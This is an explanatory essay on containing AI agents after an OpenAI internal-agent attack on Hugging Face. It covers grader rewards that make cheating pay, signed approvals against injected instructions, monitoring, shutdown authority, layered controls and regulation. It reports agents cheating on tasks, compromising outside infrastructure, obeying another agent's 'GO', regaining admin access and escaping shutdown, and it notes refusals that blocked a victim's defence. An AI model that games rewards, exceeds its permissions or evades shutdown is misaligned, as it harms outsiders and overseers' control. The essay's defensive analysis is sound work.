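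Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle." In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if their motives stay the same. This is a good reason not to rely on isolation alone, but a barrier that eventually fails can still delay an agent long enough for somebody to notice what it is doing.

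### Teaching an agent to stop

Changing what an agent tries to do would address Cotra's concern more directly. After the July attack, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that assess both whether an agent completes a task and how. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The size of these rewards matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing a task, nothing for failing, and 0.2 points for stopping and reporting that it is stuck. Cheating gives it a 50% chance of passing unnoticed, so on average cheating earns 0.5 points and the agent does better to cheat than to stop. The developer could fix this in two ways:

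- Raise the reward for stopping to 0.6 points. The agent no longer gains by cheating, but it also gains by abandoning any task that it has less than a 60% chance of completing honestly.
- Subtract 2 points when the agent is caught cheating. Cheating now earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 points on average, so stopping is better. The agent abandons only tasks on which its honest chance is below 20%.

The penalty does less harm to useful persistence, but it works only if the grader catches enough cheating. If the grader caught only 10% of cheats, cheating would earn 0.7 points on average and would again be the best choice.

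OpenAI announced its new training in August without results, so it is unclear how well the training works. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but the comparison does not show which change between the models caused the drop. Teaching agents to recognise impossible tasks will not be enough, because some agents in the British tests misbehaved on tasks they could have solved properly.

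Stopping can also be dangerous. If the hospital's agent stops responding to an intrusion at two in the morning, the intruder stays in the network, so the agent has to hand the problem to someone who is awake.

### Distrusting unauthorised instructions

During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent treated another's "GO" as permission to proceed. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them. This training should also help against prompt injection.

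Training alone is a weak defence, since more training on injection attacks has made some agents easier to hijack. An operator can add a check outside the model. Before the agent carries out a grave action, ordinary software verifies that the approval has a valid digital signature from the operator. Even a persuasive message cannot pass this check without the signature. An enemy could still steal the operator's signing key, so it must be stored where the agent cannot reach it.

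Requiring signed orders does not help when the enemy supplies a false fact. For example, an intruder might write in a log that its activity is an approved test, without telling the agent to do anything. The agent would have to confirm the claim with the security team or check it against a schedule of tests.

An agent can also be too distrustful. A nurse who reports that a computer is running a ventilator has no authority over the agent, but the agent should still consider the report. The hospital might let any staff member delay disconnecting a computer, but let only the security team authorise it. An intruder could abuse this by posing as a nurse, so each delay should alert a person and expire after a few minutes.

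### Human approval

Human approval is most valuable for actions that are hard to undo or that affect outsiders. Requiring it for every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. If the hospital's agent takes 200 protective actions a day and each review takes three minutes, somebody has to spend ten hours a day approving them and will probably stop reading them carefully. If only five of those actions are hard to undo or affect outsiders, reviewing just those five takes 15 minutes.

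Even a few approvals slow the response. The fastest intruders steal data in little more than an hour, so a hospital that needs two hours to reach a manager at night may act too late. The agent can reduce the delay by taking a reversible step immediately, such as blocking a suspicious connection, and asking for approval before doing anything more drastic.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that unreliable AI burdens defenders more than attackers, especially attackers who do not mind collateral damage. A criminal whose agent crashes a stranger's server can try another server, but a hospital cannot treat its own servers that way, so it has good reason to accept some delay.

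Approval also fails when the person doesn't understand the request or sees only the agent's own summary of it. The hospital should name one person who must decide, because people and agents tend to leave a problem to others when responsibility is shared. Silence should never count as approval, though it did for one of OpenAI's agents.

Another AI model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI offers customers a system called auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. This is much faster than asking a person every time, but the second model can also make mistakes.

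### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI retrospectively tested several of these safeguards on its own incident. All the results come from OpenAI itself, and its technical report describes some of the tests as "preliminary experiments".

The instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI attributes the improvement to ChatGPT's software in one part of its technical report and to the software of Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it is unclear which it tested. OpenAI also does not say how often the improvement was this large.

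Even that hundredfold reduction may not be enough. It would still leave about seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, and a few agents were enough to start the message board. Written instructions may also lose their influence during a long task, as the scope reminder did in Anthropic's replays.

OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI does not report how often auto-review flags harmless actions, which an operator would also need to know to judge whether the system is practical.

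Finally, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. However, after the incident, OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current version includes those improvements, this result is weaker evidence of how well the software would catch unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

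Staff also have to act on an alarm. The staff on call let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, and an earlier or more accurate alert would have made little difference if they had responded the same way.

### From an alarm to a shutdown

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes a system in which simple classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators to examine. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

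Putting the burden of proof on the people who want to continue is probably the most important part of the new rule. That requirement would have applied to the decision in June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. One hour in total would also have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took about 13 hours to gain administrator access in several places. It would be too slow against the fastest intrusions, in which attackers gain control of a network within minutes. OpenAI eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a shutdown automatically.

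Stopping an agent is harder when its operator does not know where all the copies are. OpenAI considered everything running on the internal model's family shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents left behind. A complete response therefore requires listing what is running, replacing credentials, and checking for anything the agents changed. OpenAI is developing tools to stop all tests of a given type at once and specifying who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it.

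A shutdown command creates a danger, because an enemy who captures it can switch off a defending agent just before an attack. Giving the command to several people can help. Suppose an enemy has a 5% chance of controlling each person's account, and each person has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent, the risks are as follows.

| Who can order a shutdown? | Enemy can misuse it | Operator cannot use it in time |
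|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three people | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three people together | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three people together | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Requiring two out of three people to agree before stopping an agent reduces both the risk of a false shutdown and the risk of failing to stop a harmful agent, compared with relying on one person. For an agent that could do serious harm within minutes, the operator might still prefer to let any of the three stop it and accept more false shutdowns. The hospital can make a false shutdown less harmful by keeping its ordinary security software running when the agent stops.

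Military agents that work without contact are harder to control. An operator cannot send a stop command to an agent inside an enemy's network if there is no connection, and the enemy might obtain a hidden command or use it to detect the agent. The agent could carry a second program that watches it and shuts it down when something looks wrong, or it could stop automatically after a fixed time. Both methods would sometimes end a mission needlessly. Neither is certain to work, because the agent is built to overcome security measures and the operator has no barrier around it. If the possible damage is serious enough, the safest choice is not to send the agent.

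### Why the layers have to be independent

Since every safeguard can fail, OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

Suppose an operator has three controls, such as isolation, monitoring and an automatic shutdown, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now suppose that in 2% of cases a shared weakness disables all three. In the other 98% they fail independently as before. The total is then

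0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%.

The shared weakness makes complete failure 21 times as likely. Adding more controls of the same kind hardly helps, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Chance that every control fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent controls | 0.1% |
| Three controls with the shared weakness | 2.1% |
| Four controls with the shared weakness | 2.0% |
| Three controls, one of which is free of the shared weakness | 0.3% |

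An operator should therefore look for weaknesses that its controls share before adding another one. One administrator account might control the barrier, the logs and the off switch. The monitor might run on the same model as the agent and miss the same problems. Staff can also share a mistaken belief. If everyone responsible for the controls thinks that a test cannot affect outsiders, they may all dismiss the same warning.

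The calculation assumes a single attempt, but agents can keep trying. If 1,200 agents, roughly the number on OpenAI's July message board, each had an independent 0.1% chance of getting past all three controls, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If agents share their discoveries, others could then follow the first one through. Early detection is therefore especially valuable, because it limits the number of attempts. The risk from repeated attempts also supports Cotra's argument, since agents without a goal of getting out will make fewer attempts.

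### Delaying and hardening against other people's agents

Defenders cannot retrain a criminal's agent or limit its permissions, but they can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, harden likely targets, detect attacks and disrupt them. Much of this is still untested against highly autonomous agents.

The first step in delaying harmful agents is to prevent the theft of advanced models. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so a data centre can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves it. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing one terabyte would take 100 days. The limit protects an agent's instructions and supporting software much less, because they are far smaller.

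Developers can also give trusted defenders access to a new model before everyone else, as they did in spring 2026 with models that were unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. The head start may be short. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China is expected to match these models within slightly less than a year, if it has not already. The head start is therefore useful mainly if defenders spend it fixing their systems.

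AI can help defenders find and repair flaws in software. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, autonomous systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 68%. A task took 45 minutes and cost $152 on average. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The systems also left about a fifth of the flaws they found unrepaired, and an attacker with the same tools could find those flaws and use them to break in.

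Installing repairs is often slower than writing them. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, reported in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws being exploited, while attackers took about five days on average to start exploiting them. Faster discovery could even leave a hospital worse off if it has to test each update and cannot take its medical systems offline. CSIS wants Congress to fund help for small businesses, local utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. This seems a better use of public money than tools for large companies, which can afford to buy their own.

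### Detecting and disrupting attacks

Detection can work against capable agents. According to OpenAI's first statement about the July attack, Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detected and stopped it. Decoys are also promising. In an experiment by Singer and colleagues, AI attackers used about 90% of their commands on decoys. Better agents may learn to recognise them, however.

A victim may see only a small part of an attack that passes through several companies. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. With a standing arrangement to share evidence such as stolen credentials, victims, AI developers and computing providers might have made the connection days earlier.

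Once defenders have identified an attack, they can try to cut off the services the agent needs. An AI developer can close the agent's account, a computing provider can stop its machines, and a network operator can block its traffic. These measures work best early, while the agent depends on only a few suppliers. They are much less effective against an open-weight model running on private hardware, or against copies in several countries whose authorities do not cooperate.

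Disrupting an agent can also hurt other people. Closing one account affects few people, but cutting power to a data centre could shut down services for thousands of customers. Some researchers have considered disconnecting large parts of the internet in an extreme emergency, but that would need cooperation from many countries and might do more damage than the agent would.

A more speculative idea is to plant material that misleads or disables an attacking agent. Such traps could be useful additions on a well-guarded network, but depending on them would be unwise because defenders rarely know which model they face or what it will read, and they may encounter it only briefly.

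### Refusals that hinder defenders

A model that refuses to help with attacks can also refuse to help a victim during an emergency, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the July attack. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model for part of the response, which Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial* identifies as GLM 5.2.

GLM 5.2 is Chinese, while the attacking agents and their victim were American. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) uses the case to show how closely the two countries' AI industries depend on each other. The case also complicates the argument for delay, because restricting open-weight models might have kept a tool from some attackers but would also have taken one from Hugging Face.

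Developers can reduce this problem by checking who their users are. In August, OpenAI launched a programme with two tiers of access for security work, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Approved defenders should then get fewer refusals than unknown users. However, criminals can steal an approved account, and a small clinic may not know it should apply. A hospital should arrange access before an attack and keep a capable open-weight model ready in case its supplier refuses or its internet connection fails.

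### Voluntary measures and legal requirements

Most of OpenAI's changes since July are voluntary, and some were expensive. The company paused work on its most capable models, including the then unreleased Astra, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Companies can adopt voluntary measures quickly and tailor them to their own systems. But they can also drop these measures when a competitor gets ahead, and outsiders may be unable to check whether companies are keeping their promises. Cotra wants rules "that are enforced uniformly and fairly", so that a careful company does not lose out to a careless one.

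American federal law requires very little of AI developers. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that it does not require them to report on internal models or incidents. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CSIS supports such reviews and wants them to cover misaligned behaviour as well as dangerous skills. But a review before release would not have covered the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

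The government has sometimes gone beyond voluntary measures. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Such powers can stop a dangerous release quickly, but companies cannot easily prepare for unpublished requirements.

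Congress had not passed any of the three main proposals for regulating advanced AI by 4 December 2026. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that matter for cyber agents:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
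- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties.

The provisions of the SAFE AI Act fit the Hugging Face case best. Evaluators inside a company could see models that it never releases, and liability would give the company a financial reason to protect outsiders. CNAS also wants the government to clarify what reasonable care requires of developers and when they are liable for cyber harm. That would also help careful companies, which would know in advance what a court expected of them.

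Legal requirements will not stop criminals or hostile states, and a badly written rule could oblige companies to maintain a safeguard after it has stopped working. Laws can also be slow to take effect. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If the trend METR reported in November continued, the length of task that AI models can complete would double five times in that period, making it 32 times as long.
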